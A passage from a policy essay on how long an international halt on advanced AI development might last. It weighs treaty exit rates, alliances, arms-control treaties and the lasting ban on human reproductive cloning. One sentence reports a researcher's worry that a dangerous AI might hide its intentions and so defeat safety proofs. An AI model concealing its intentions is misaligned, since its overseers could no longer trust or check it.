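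But these obstacles protect only the wording of a ban. A compute limit that Congress never lowered would restrict AI development less every year as algorithms improved. The political scientist Jacob Hacker uses the term "drift" for a policy losing its effect because nobody updates it as circumstances change. Companies that wanted a weaker halt could then lobby against every update instead of seeking repeal.

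### Whether a halt would shrink its own opposition

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) that policies change the politics around them, an effect known as policy feedback. For instance, people arrange their lives around a pension and then vote to protect it.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) explains why some American reforms last and others unravel. Congress removed many tax breaks in 1986 but left in place the system that produced them, and later Congresses added new ones. Airline deregulation was much more durable. Congress closed the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines reorganised their businesses around competition.

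By this logic, a halt would be most vulnerable at the start, when the industry it had stopped was still rich and ready to resume. After a decade, investors might have put their money elsewhere and engineers might have found other careers. Some people would by then depend on the ban for their jobs, including its inspectors and any workers whom more capable AI would have replaced. Some AI companies might defend it too, because a firm selling permitted models would have less reason to fear that a competitor would make them obsolete.

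However, a halt may not shrink the industry enough. Under MIRI's draft, the largest firms could still profit from existing models and new applications, and keep paying lobbyists. Banning these products too would weaken the companies, but would take useful services away from the public and probably create many new opponents.

### The fear that nobody would restart

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher (not the Barnett who helped define MIRI's "Halt"), argued in the 2023 debate over pausing AI that restrictions could last too long. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with leaving it unregulated, and had no fixed, predictable expiry date. These restrictions wouldn't necessarily last forever.

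Barnett described three ways a halt might be prolonged. Governments could pass an open-ended ban, or keep extending a temporary one, much as Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. They could also regulate so strictly that building advanced AI was legal but nearly impossible in practice. People who cared little about catastrophe might support any of these to protect their jobs. Barnett also doubted that companies required to prove a new system safe could do so within decades, because a dangerous AI might hide its intentions.

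The estimate is Barnett's personal judgement, given without a calculation. It is the chance that governments both impose such restrictions and keep them, so the chance that restrictions would last once imposed must be at least as high. But Barnett also thought that keeping a halt for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, because any country that broke it could become immensely rich.

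Nora Belrose, another AI researcher in the same debate, doubted that governments could establish a worldwide pause and thought a partial one would make AI more dangerous. Belrose argued that researchers learn to align AI by testing ideas on real systems and correcting their mistakes, and that a pause would leave them with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test. Work would move underground or to countries with looser rules, while chips would keep improving. If chip performance for the price doubled every two and a half years, the rate Belrose used, it would be 16 times as high after ten years and 256 times as high after twenty. Lifting the pause could then cause a sudden and dangerous jump in capability.

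The first objection has weakened since 2023, because a halt adopted now would leave researchers much more capable models to study. MIRI's draft partly answers the last objection by restricting research on better AI chips. Belrose's political forecast is harder to answer. She expected a culture war over when to lift a pause, "almost totally divorced from the actual state of safety research", and growing pressure on governments to end it quickly as countries outside the pause caught up. But Barnett noted that the prospect of a sudden jump in AI capabilities could also make people afraid to end the pause, and this fear would grow each year they waited.

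A halt could continue in practice after governments lifted it. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) attributes AI progress to cheaper computing and rising investment, and argues that investment depends heavily on momentum. Investors who lost confidence would be hard to win back, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. The shrinking of the industry that wolajacy fears is the same policy feedback that would help a halt survive.

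Momentum may matter less than this suggests. If computing kept getting cheaper at Belrose's rate, a training run that cost $1 billion when the halt began would cost about $63 million ten years later, and a restart would need far fewer enthusiastic investors. The cost would not fall this way if the halt also stopped chips from improving.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of an extremely long stop low, because people are unlikely to forget such a valuable technology. She compares the worry to refusing to let someone put out the fire you are burning in, in case you can never get warm again. This is a good answer to the fear that AI would be lost forever, but a weaker one to Barnett, since people could remember what AI offered and still spend fifteen years failing to agree on how to lift the ban.

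### What to look for in the evidence

The theories of decay and persistence predict different things about existing bans, treaties and AI rules:

| Where to look | Favours decay | Favours persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | One leader can end the ban, or legislators must keep renewing it | The ban continues unless several independent bodies agree to end it |
| Changes of leader | Successors drop limits they inherited | Successors keep limits they once opposed |
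| The restricted industry | Companies stay rich, organised and ready to resume | Money and skilled people move elsewhere |
| Public opinion | Support falls as costs rise or quiet years pass | Support holds, or few people demand repeal |
| Enforcement | Exceptions multiply and limits go out of date | An agency updates the limits and punishes violations |

A halt's survival depends less on whether the public loses interest than on whether organised opponents remain when it does. Downs expected people to lose interest even in problems whose agencies survived. Even a long-lasting ban is weak evidence about AI if few people wanted to do what it prohibited, because it would have faced little organised opposition.

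## What treaty records show about withdrawal, expiry and changes of leader

States seldom leave treaties formally. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 documented exits from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, exits came to between 0.5% and 1.3% of all ratifications since 1945, or very roughly 0.1% to 0.3% a year.

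If each of a halt's two founders had a 0.2% chance of leaving every year, the chance that both were still members after thirty years would be 89%. But Helfer's figures cover treaties on every subject, many of which require little of their members. Some of the exits were also administrative, such as a foreign ministry clearing out obsolete agreements or a state leaving an old treaty because it had ratified the replacement.

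Withdrawals were concentrated in a few treaties. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had ever had a member withdraw. Among the 265 treaties from 1945 to 1949, the share was 14%. Older treaties have had more time to lose members, but Helfer also suggests that treaties may have a "shelf life", after which states abandon them as outdated. States could abandon a halt early if its limits fell behind the technology.

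These figures don't count states that stay in a treaty and cheat. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin admitted as Russia's president that Moscow had violated it. Helfer points out that political scientists often treat leaving and cheating as the same thing, although a state that leaves does so publicly and gives up its say in the treaty's decisions. A state that publicly left an AI halt would at least warn the other members, unlike one that stayed and trained a model in secret.

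### Leaving international organisations

A halt with inspectors and a governing council would be an international organisation as well as a treaty. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, searched news reports and archives for exits from 534 organisations. They found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, with no upward trend. Withdrawals clustered in periods of upheaval, such as 1935 to 1940, when the Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization.

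In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, but this is less dramatic than it looks. Only a handful of them are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations it belongs to. Most of the others outside the UN are forums, funds or programmes. The list also includes the United Nations University, which has no member states.

By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave, because the purpose is usually to get better terms. In 2018, for instance, the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower postal costs and stayed. A country that threatened to leave a halt might likewise get the other members to raise the compute limit, and the halt would then survive with weaker rules.

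Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that countries are more likely to leave international organisations when they want different policies from the other members and when their relative power is declining. A declining country has reason to press its demands now, because its bargaining position will only get worse. A halt could put the leading country in this position if it froze that country's models while rivals caught up in chips. But they also find that countries are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement, and that populist or nationalist governments don't systematically leave more often than others.

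About half of the countries that withdraw later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, under Ronald Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left under Donald Trump and returned under Joe Biden. It is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. UNESCO can survive this, but a halt might not, because a country could leave for two years, train a much more capable model and keep it after rejoining.

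Most withdrawals don't lead to others, but further withdrawals are more likely after a powerful country leaves. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight countries followed within five years. Organisations usually survive the loss of a member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubt that withdrawals are generally linked to an organisation's death, but losing founding members raises the risk. A halt led by the United States and China would probably collapse if either left.

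### Expiry dates and exit clauses

MIRI's draft has no end date, whereas the typical international agreement lasts for a fixed period, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a book by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos. The book is based on her random sample of just over 200 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than 80% of the economic agreements in the sample last for a fixed period, as do just over half of the environmental ones.

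Most agreements also let a member leave early. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that 70% of the agreements in its sample have a withdrawal clause, and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a state suspend some of its obligations without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, have no escape clause, no withdrawal clause and no end date.

States may accept more obligations if they know they can get out of them. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) argues that governments may refuse to sign an agreement at all if they expect circumstances to change what it is worth to them. A fixed term protects them against this, and states use fixed terms more often when the future is more uncertain. The value of AI in twenty years is highly uncertain, so on this reasoning governments would be more likely to join a halt that came up for renewal than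 an open-ended one.

Easy exits also have drawbacks, however. Helfer notes that states may use them whenever a treaty becomes inconvenient, and that states that expect their partners to leave will put less effort into complying. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents a formal model in which countries do best to cooperate less deeply from the start if exit is possible. In a halt, this might mean a higher compute limit or fewer restrictions on research.

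Notice periods let a state leave an agreement, but not suddenly. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements and found longer notice periods where members had more to gain by cheating. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied which agreements states signed, using data on 619 environmental agreements, mainly from 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, perhaps because these protected them from a partner's sudden exit, although few agreements had such long periods. States also preferred the kinds of withdrawal clause they had signed before. These findings are about signing, and don't show that members of agreements with long notice periods stay longer.

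It is hard to measure whether a clause makes a treaty last, because negotiators choose clauses to suit the problem. Suppose a one-year notice period halves the chance of a state leaving, but negotiators use it only in treaties that states would otherwise be three times as likely to leave as other treaties. Those treaties would still lose members one and a half times as often as the rest, and the clause would look harmful. A long notice period could also look more effective than it is, because governments that fully intend to stay may readily agree to one.

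Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not solve the problem either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states generally can't withdraw from a treaty without such a clause unless its members meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state might still try to leave by claiming that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke suggests this could apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. A government that wanted to leave but had no legal way to do so might also break the agreement.

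### When a new leader inherits the promise

Military alliances provide the best statistics on changes of leader. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) covers alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. When a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had, nondemocracies became more likely to break these alliances before their scheduled end. Such changes had no effect in democracies.

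If this carried over to a halt, American elections would threaten it less than they seem to. The greater threat would be a new leadership in China with a different base of support, which would presumably happen less often than a change of party in Washington. But a halt is only loosely comparable to an alliance, and Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) warn in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* that democracies' alliances may last longer because of which partnerships they choose to formalise, not because democracies keep promises better.

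Members of an alliance also have to do relatively little until a war starts. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that states honoured their alliance commitments in war about 75% of the time. That failure rate of about one in four is much more worrying than Helfer's exit rates, and it may be a better guide to what happens when promises become hard to keep. It could overstate the problem, since aggressors may prefer to attack countries whose allies look unreliable. But a halt would require its members to give something up every year, so they would always have some reason to break their promises.

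Alliances can end for reasons other than a change of leader. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) examined 304 alliances between pairs of states, signed between 1816 and 1989. A member's violation ended 34% of them, and the members replaced another 25% with a new agreement. Alliances were more likely to end early if a member had become much stronger or weaker since signing, if its political system had changed, if it had found new allies, or if the outside threat had faded. A halt would face that last risk if governments came to think AI was less dangerous. Alliances with a fixed term were easier to renegotiate, which lends some support to Koremenos's view of end dates.

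The Paris Agreement on climate change shows that US membership in a treaty can depend on who is president. Barack Obama took the United States into it without a Senate vote. Trump took the country out, Biden brought it back in 2021, and Trump took it out again in January 2026. Finke found no other member that had used the withdrawal clause.

Members of the Paris Agreement could not give notice to leave until it had been in force for three years, and the notice then took another year, so the first US exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. If the wait had been three months longer, Biden could have cancelled the notice, as he did with Trump's first attempt to leave the World Health Organization. By Trump's second term the three-year bar had expired, and the one-year notice period ended with three years of his presidency left. The twelve-month notice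 period in MIRI's draft would also end while a hostile president was still in office, unless the notice came late in the term.

### How comparable treaties provide for their own end

Finke surveyed eight agreements or pairs of agreements on weapons and the environment and found none with criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Some have an end date, but most of the rules concern how a single state may leave.

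| Agreement | Duration | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Until at least the end of 1936 | Two years; one state's notice ends the treaty for all | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | Three months | North Korea left in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
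| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | No exits, but some violations |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone (1985, 1987) | No end date | One year, after the first four years | No exits |
| START (1991) and its successor New START (2010) | 15 and 10 years, with possible extensions | Six and three months | Both expired; Russia had suspended its part in New START |
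| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year, after the first three years | The United States left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months | No exits; no nuclear-armed state joined |

So it is normal for a treaty to have no exit criteria. But most of these treaties, such as the ban on biological weapons, didn't need any, because the governments that made them never wanted the banned activity to resume. A halt on AI would be unusual in banning something that many of its supporters hope to do eventually, and the survey contains no example of governments agreeing that it was time to resume a banned activity.

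The terms of MIRI's draft most resemble those of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has unlimited duration and requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. No country has left that treaty, but the countries with nuclear weapons never joined it. A halt joined only by countries with no advanced AI might also keep all its members while doing almost nothing to reduce the danger.

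The same problem affects the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty has lost only one of about 190 members in more than fifty years, but many of the others had little prospect of building a bomb or little wish to, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea, which did want a bomb, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, changed its mind before the notice ran out, left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Many members still don't recognise its withdrawal as valid.

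The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a closer parallel to a halt between two great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles, including defences that nobody had yet developed. Either could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". Helfer notes that clauses like this let the state that wants to leave make that judgement alone. MIRI's draft has a similar clause.

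Six American presidents, from both parties, stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. George W. Bush then gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, saying that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and rogue states. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Washington was less worried about how Moscow would respond. Bush didn't ask for the consent of the Senate, which had approved the treaty in 1972. A treaty may therefore protect a halt less well than a statute, which a president can't repeal alone.

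The Washington Naval Treaty also resembles a compute limit, because it capped the size and gun calibre of warships, including ships not yet designed. Several members broke its spirit or its terms before Japan ended it. The treaty lasted about fourteen years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty.

Two treaties are too few to predict how long a halt would last. They do show that great powers can forgo a military advantage for years, and that one may eventually decide it wants the advantage more than the agreement. Missile defence improved so slowly that the United States still had no reliable way to stop a large Russian attack when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Forbidden AI would get cheaper to build every year, so the temptation to leave a halt would probably grow much faster.

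## Why the ban on human reproductive cloning has lasted

As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. Scientists have been able to clone mammals from adult cells since 1996, and no worldwide treaty forbids them to try it on humans. People who want to restrain AI often cite this restraint as proof that humanity can leave a feasible technology alone. With hardly any inspection, it has lasted almost thirty years, about as long as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Whether that is encouraging for an AI halt depends on why the restraint has lasted.

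### How cloning works

Researchers clone mammals by a method called somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any body cell other than an egg or sperm, and its nucleus contains a full set of the donor's DNA. *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* and *Physiological basis for xenotransplantation from genetically modified pigs to humans* describe the main steps:

1. Researchers remove the chromosomes from an unfertilised egg.
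2. They place a body cell from the donor against the emptied egg and fuse the two, often with an electric current.
3. The current, or a chemical, makes the egg start dividing as if a sperm had fertilised it.
4. If the embryo develops normally for several days, they transfer it to the womb of a surrogate mother.

Reproductive cloning involves putting a cloned embryo in a womb, with the aim of a birth. In therapeutic cloning, researchers instead let the embryo grow to about 100 cells and then take stem cells from it, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. As *Tissue engineering, stem cells, cloning, and parthenogenesis* explains, these cells would match the patient's immune system, so the patient wouldn't need drugs to prevent rejection. A law can therefore ban cloned babies and still allow the medical research by forbidding anyone to put a cloned embryo in a womb.

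Cloning was very wasteful from the start. The Scottish team behind Dolly the sheep created 277 cloned embryos, and 90% failed to develop long enough to be implanted, according to The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*. Dolly was the only lamb born, a success rate of less than 0.4%.

### Bans that were supposed to be temporary

The team announced Dolly's birth in February 1997, and President Bill Clinton gave a panel of advisers ninety days to recommend a policy on cloning people. *Recommendations of the Commission* (National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 1997) reports that the members disagreed about the ethics of cloning but agreed that it was too dangerous for the child, so they asked Congress to ban it for that reason. They called it "critical" that the ban include a sunset clause, which would make Congress decide after three to five years whether the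 ban was still needed. Before then, an oversight body would report on the science and the ethical questions. The members called the choice between eventually allowing cloning and banning it permanently "for the moment, an open question".

Clinton proposed a ban in June 1997 (Clinton 1997, *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*). A draft of the bill in the files of the White House's Domestic Policy Council gave the commission four and a half years to report on whether to continue the ban.

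No industry in cloning people ever appeared. ETC Group, a campaign organisation then called RAFI, had dismissed the temporary ban with the words "A five year ban is no ban at all." It predicted that the ban would expire just as commercial cloning became possible, when the decision would belong to a new president and Congress and biotechnology companies would have had time to let the outcry fade. This prediction was sensible, and Downs's theory of public attention would suggest much the same.

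*Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning*, a 2002 report by a panel of the US National Academies, also called for a legal ban. The panel wanted a scientific review within five years, and said the country should reconsider the ban only if that review found cloning likely to be safe and effective and a broad national dialogue suggested it was time. These conditions are close to the two in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, scientific consensus and public buy-in, and are just as vague about who would judge what the public wanted.

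Congress never passed a ban, so neither set of review terms took effect. Some other legislatures did put end dates or reviews into law. California banned reproductive cloning for five years in 1997 and made the ban permanent in 2002, after an advisory committee reported. Israel passed a five-year ban in 1999 and renewed it more than once.

Australia banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning in 2002 and required an independent review within three years. The reviewers recommended keeping the ban on reproductive cloning but allowing therapeutic cloning under licence. Parliament agreed in 2006, though the change passed the Senate by only two votes. Scientists and patients' groups had campaigned to allow therapeutic cloning, but hardly anybody had asked for reproductive cloning.

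Matthew Barnett, who fears that a halt on AI would last too long, counts cloning among the temporary moratoriums that became indefinite bans. The record partly supports this, since legislators had several chances to let a ban on reproductive cloning lapse and didn't take them. But cloning was still dangerous, which gave them a good reason to keep the ban, so their decisions don't show whether a legislature would have lifted one after the danger had passed.

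### A patchwork of laws

The nearest thing to a cloning treaty is a protocol that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened for signature in January 1998. It bans creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It has no end date, but a member can leave on three months' notice. The convention it belongs to provides for regular review as the science develops. About two dozen countries have ratified the protocol, but Britain and Germany never signed it.

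The United Nations failed to agree on a treaty banning reproductive cloning, although almost no government wanted to allow it. France and Germany proposed a treaty in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also ban therapeutic cloning, which countries with stem cell programmes refused to accept. In November 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the subject. The General Assembly then gave up on a treaty and, in March 2005, approved a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Of the UN's 191 members, 84 voted for the declaration, 34 voted against it and 37 abstained.

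Governments negotiating a halt on AI could fail in the same way. They might all agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet, but be unable to agree on how much other AI research to ban with it.

About fifty countries had banned reproductive cloning by 2007, according to a report from the United Nations University, and more recent counts usually give about seventy. Most countries, including the United States at the federal level, have no specific law against it. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* describes several failed bills, including one from Senator Dianne Feinstein that would have fined people $1 million for implanting a cloned embryo, protected therapeutic cloning, and expired after ten years. The House of Representatives passed bans on both reproductive and therapeutic cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate didn't. Another attempt, by a Democrat in 2009,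 attracted sixty Republican co-sponsors but only two Democratic ones and never reached a vote, according to The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015).

The obstacles that protect an existing American law also make it hard to pass a new one, as Tsebelis's theory of veto players would predict.

The United States instead has a collection of partial restrictions. About fifteen states ban reproductive cloning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has said since 1998 that anyone attempting it needs the agency's permission, though some lawyers doubt that the FDA has the power to require this. Congress also forbids federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. That rule is part of an annual spending bill and lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done for about three decades. A restriction that expires by default can therefore last a long time.

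Cloning laws can also become outdated. In November 2001 a British court ruled that the country's embryo law didn't cover embryos made by nuclear transfer, because its definition assumed fertilisation. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* reports that laws elsewhere define the forbidden act in several ways, and that narrow definitions can't keep up with new methods. It describes a proposal to ban implanting any embryo that is nearly genetically identical to a person who exists or has existed, however the embryo was made.

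Some governments have strengthened their rules as the science advanced. In 2021, three years after researchers in China cloned monkeys, the country made it a crime to implant a cloned human embryo. Japan has had criminal penalties for human cloning since 2000, and in July 2026 its parliament passed a law to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026). Outdated wording has been a smaller problem for cloning bans than it probably would be for an AI halt, because legislators have faced a new technique only every decade or so, while a compute limit would need updating almost every year.

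### What cloners have achieved since Dolly

Monkeys are the closest animals to humans that anyone has cloned by nuclear transfer, and they have been difficult.

| Clones | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly the sheep (1996) | 29 | 13 | 1 |
| Long-tailed macaques, from fetal cells (2018) | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaques, from adult cells (2018) | 181 | 42 | 2, both of which soon died |
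| Copies of a gene-edited long-tailed macaque (2019) | 325 | 65 | 5 |
| Rhesus macaque (2024) | 11 | 7 | 1 |

*Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, the paper that announced the rhesus clone, gives the usual live birth rate from cloning as 1% to 3% for most mammals and 5% to 20% for cattle. An earlier rhesus clone had lived for less than twelve hours. The researchers had noticed that many cloned embryos failed because the cells that form the placenta were defective, so they replaced those cells with ones from an ordinary embryo. Their monkey was still healthy after two years. But they had started with 113 cloned embryos, so even this method had a live birth rate below 1%.

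Birth rates also understate the danger, because many clones are born sick. *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer* reports the transfer of 18,649 cloned embryos to 193 sows, which gave birth to 318 piglets. Of these, 75 were stillborn, another 100 died soon afterwards, and only 97 were healthy and developed normally, or one for every 192 embryos. The pigs were also genetically modified, which may have caused some of the problems. If human cloning had the same results as the 2018 experiment with adult monkey cells, of 42 women who received embryos, 22 would become pregnant and none would have a child who survived.

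Researchers have completed the early steps of cloning with human cells. In 2013 a team in Oregon took stem cells from cloned human embryos, and others soon did the same using cells from adults. They didn't try to start a pregnancy, and nobody has produced evidence of a successful pregnancy from a cloned human embryo. The best-known claim comes from Clonaid, a company linked to a religion whose followers believe extraterrestrials created humanity. Paul notes in *The Historical Development of Cloning Technology and the Role of Regulation* that Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned baby on 27 December 2002, followed by a second. The company never allowed an independent DNA test.

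A cloned child would look like any other, and no inspectors are searching for one, so somebody could already have cloned a person in secret.

Meanwhile, cloning other mammals has become a business. ViaGen, a company in Texas, clones pet dogs and cats for about $50,000 each, and breeders clone prize cattle and polo ponies. In 2008 the FDA concluded that meat and milk from cloned cattle, pigs and goats were as safe as any other. Conservationists have also cloned endangered animals. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* traces the field back to frog embryos in 1952 and says that most cloning research never tried to produce live offspring.

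### Why nobody has broken the ban

The danger to the child is the most obvious explanation. A doctor who tried to clone a person would probably cause a series of miscarriages, and perhaps the birth of a very sick baby, before succeeding. Almost every government and scientific body that has examined cloning has cited this danger as a reason to ban it. But the danger has never gone away, so nobody knows how long the ban would survive without it. The New Atlantis, a journal that also opposes cloning on moral grounds, points out that people who object only on safety grounds tend to favour revisiting the question after a few years.

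The danger of cloning doesn't deter everyone. Around 2000, a couple who had lost a baby son paid for a Clonaid laboratory in West Virginia. FDA officials found it in 2001, and the company agreed not to attempt human cloning in the United States. The agency got this agreement without any federal law against cloning, although having only one such laboratory to deal with helped.

Moral revulsion has also been strong and lasting. Gallup has asked Americans about cloning since 2001, and in every poll fewer than one in five have considered cloning humans morally acceptable. Many more accept cloning animals. Some of this opposition is religious, and some comes from a fear that parents would treat a cloned child as a copy or a product. These objections would remain even if cloning became safe.

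However, few people have wanted to clone a person. Nobody has given a convincing reason to do it, according to the stem cell scientist Robin Lovell-Badge in Genetic Literacy Project's *Will ‘common sense’ keep us from making human clones?*. A physician and a bioethicist argue in The Scientist's *The Reproductive Technology Advances No One Asked For* that a new reproductive technique is worth developing only if it offers specific benefits for health or infertility. Most infertile couples can already have children by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), if necessary with donated eggs or sperm. Cloning would mainly appeal to the few people who can't or won't use these methods, and to some bereaved parents.

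Governments had even less to gain. A clone inherits the donor's genes but none of the donor's knowledge, and takes as long as anyone else to grow up. If a country had cloned its best physicists in 1998, the first clones would only recently have finished graduate school, and they might not have chosen physics. In the repeated game, breaking the cloning ban never had a much higher payoff than keeping it, and that payoff hasn't grown.

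The ban also had no organised opponents. The American biotechnology industry's main lobbying group supported a ban on reproductive cloning and concentrated on keeping therapeutic cloning legal. Companies lost nothing by giving up reproductive cloning, and firmly opposing it made cloning for medical research easier to defend.

Medical research also came to depend less on cloning. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found a way to turn ordinary mouse cells back into something like embryonic stem cells, and researchers did the same with human cells a year later. The method offered tissue matched to a patient without the use of eggs or embryos. Scientists who might have pushed for looser cloning laws had this easier method to work on instead.

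These explanations are hard to separate because all of them have been true for most of the period. The best comparison is Australia, where many opponents of cloning found both reproductive and therapeutic cloning immoral, but Parliament legalised only therapeutic cloning, which patients and scientists wanted. This suggests that revulsion is much more effective at sustaining a ban when few people want what is banned.

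### Cloning as a precedent for AI

People who cite cloning in arguments about AI explain the restraint differently. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, lists human cloning and advanced biological weapons among the technologies that humanity could have pursued but chose not to in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023). Tegmark, the institute's president, compared unregulated AGI to human cloning in a talk described in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). He attributes the restraint mainly to stigma, saying in TheBlaze's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* that people feared losing control of their own species and cloning "became so stigmatized it just didn't happen".

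Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, emphasises that countries barely pursued cloning even without an explicit agreement. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, cites human cloning as an existing red line while discussing a possible ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues look mainly to arms control for precedents, and want governments to use their experience of restricting research on nuclear and chemical weapons, where states had much more to gain by cheating than they do with cloning.

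A halt on AI would share some of the conditions that protected the cloning ban, but not the ones that kept demand low.

| Why the cloning ban lasted | Would a halt on AI have the same protection? |
|---|---|
| Danger | Partly. The possible harm is much greater, but experts disagree about how likely it is, and models short of the danger are useful. |
| Moral revulsion | Only weakly so far. Many people fear AI, but few are disgusted by it. |
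| Small demand | No. Businesses and the public already use AI and would want better versions. |
| No advantage for countries | No, unless governments believe that nobody could control superintelligence. |
| No organised lobby | No. Large companies already exist to build what a halt would ban. |
| Substitutes | Partly. Existing models and specialised systems could provide some of the benefits. |

The cloning ban may be a weak precedent for a halt on AI, because people gave up very little when they gave up cloning, and AI could be worth far more. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that few if any past technologies could have raised output tenfold. There are therefore almost no examples of governments restraining something so valuable. The paper concludes that regulation might delay AI's economic effects, but finds no compelling reason to expect a delay of several decades.

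Barnett made a similar objection in the 2023 debate. He pointed out that several well-funded companies were already trying to build AGI, which he didn't think had ever been true of human cloning. His rough impression was that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas training an AGI might eventually cost about one million, and the developer could then copy it. The cloning ban could continue after someone cloned a child, but one successful violation of an AI halt might defeat its whole purpose because the AGI could be copied.

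Grace answers that superintelligence may not be valuable at all. If it would probably destroy whoever built it, it is worth less than nothing to them, and they should have no economic incentive to build it. Aguirre adds that humanity could get nearly all the benefits it wants from AI that is less capable and easier to control. If they are right, the world would give up little by banning superintelligence, just as it gave up little by banning cloned babies.

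But this depends on governments and companies believing it. With cloning, anyone could see the dead lambs and piglets. An AI company sees each new model do more and earn more than the last, and may reasonably hope the next one will too. A halt that began well short of superintelligence would also forbid systems that might have been safe and very profitable.

### Could a taboo keep the demand low?

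Demand for cloning may be small partly because people condemn it. A scientist who announced a plan to clone babies would struggle to find funding, colleagues or a hospital. Investors would expect no legal market, and parents who liked the idea might be ashamed to say so. With nobody developing human cloning, it remains dangerous, which gives people another reason to condemn it. If so, the ban looks easy to maintain partly because it has helped to reduce interest in cloning.

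Pet cloning offers some support for this. It uses the same basic method and also began with very low success rates, but people objected to it less, and companies found customers willing to pay $50,000. Perhaps they would have found customers for human cloning too. But people who want to clone a pet wouldn't necessarily want to clone a child, so we can't use this comparison to estimate how much demand the taboo suppressed.

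IVF is a less encouraging comparison. In the early 1970s many doctors and religious leaders considered it dangerous and unnatural. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund it, and the American Medical Association called for a moratorium. The researchers continued with private money. After the first IVF baby was born healthy in 1978, a Gallup poll found that about 60% of Americans approved of the procedure, and more than ten million IVF babies have been born since. The disapproval faded once people saw that IVF could give couples the children they badly wanted. A taboo on AI might collapse just as quickly if a country broke the halt and used the forbidden system to cure a common cancer.

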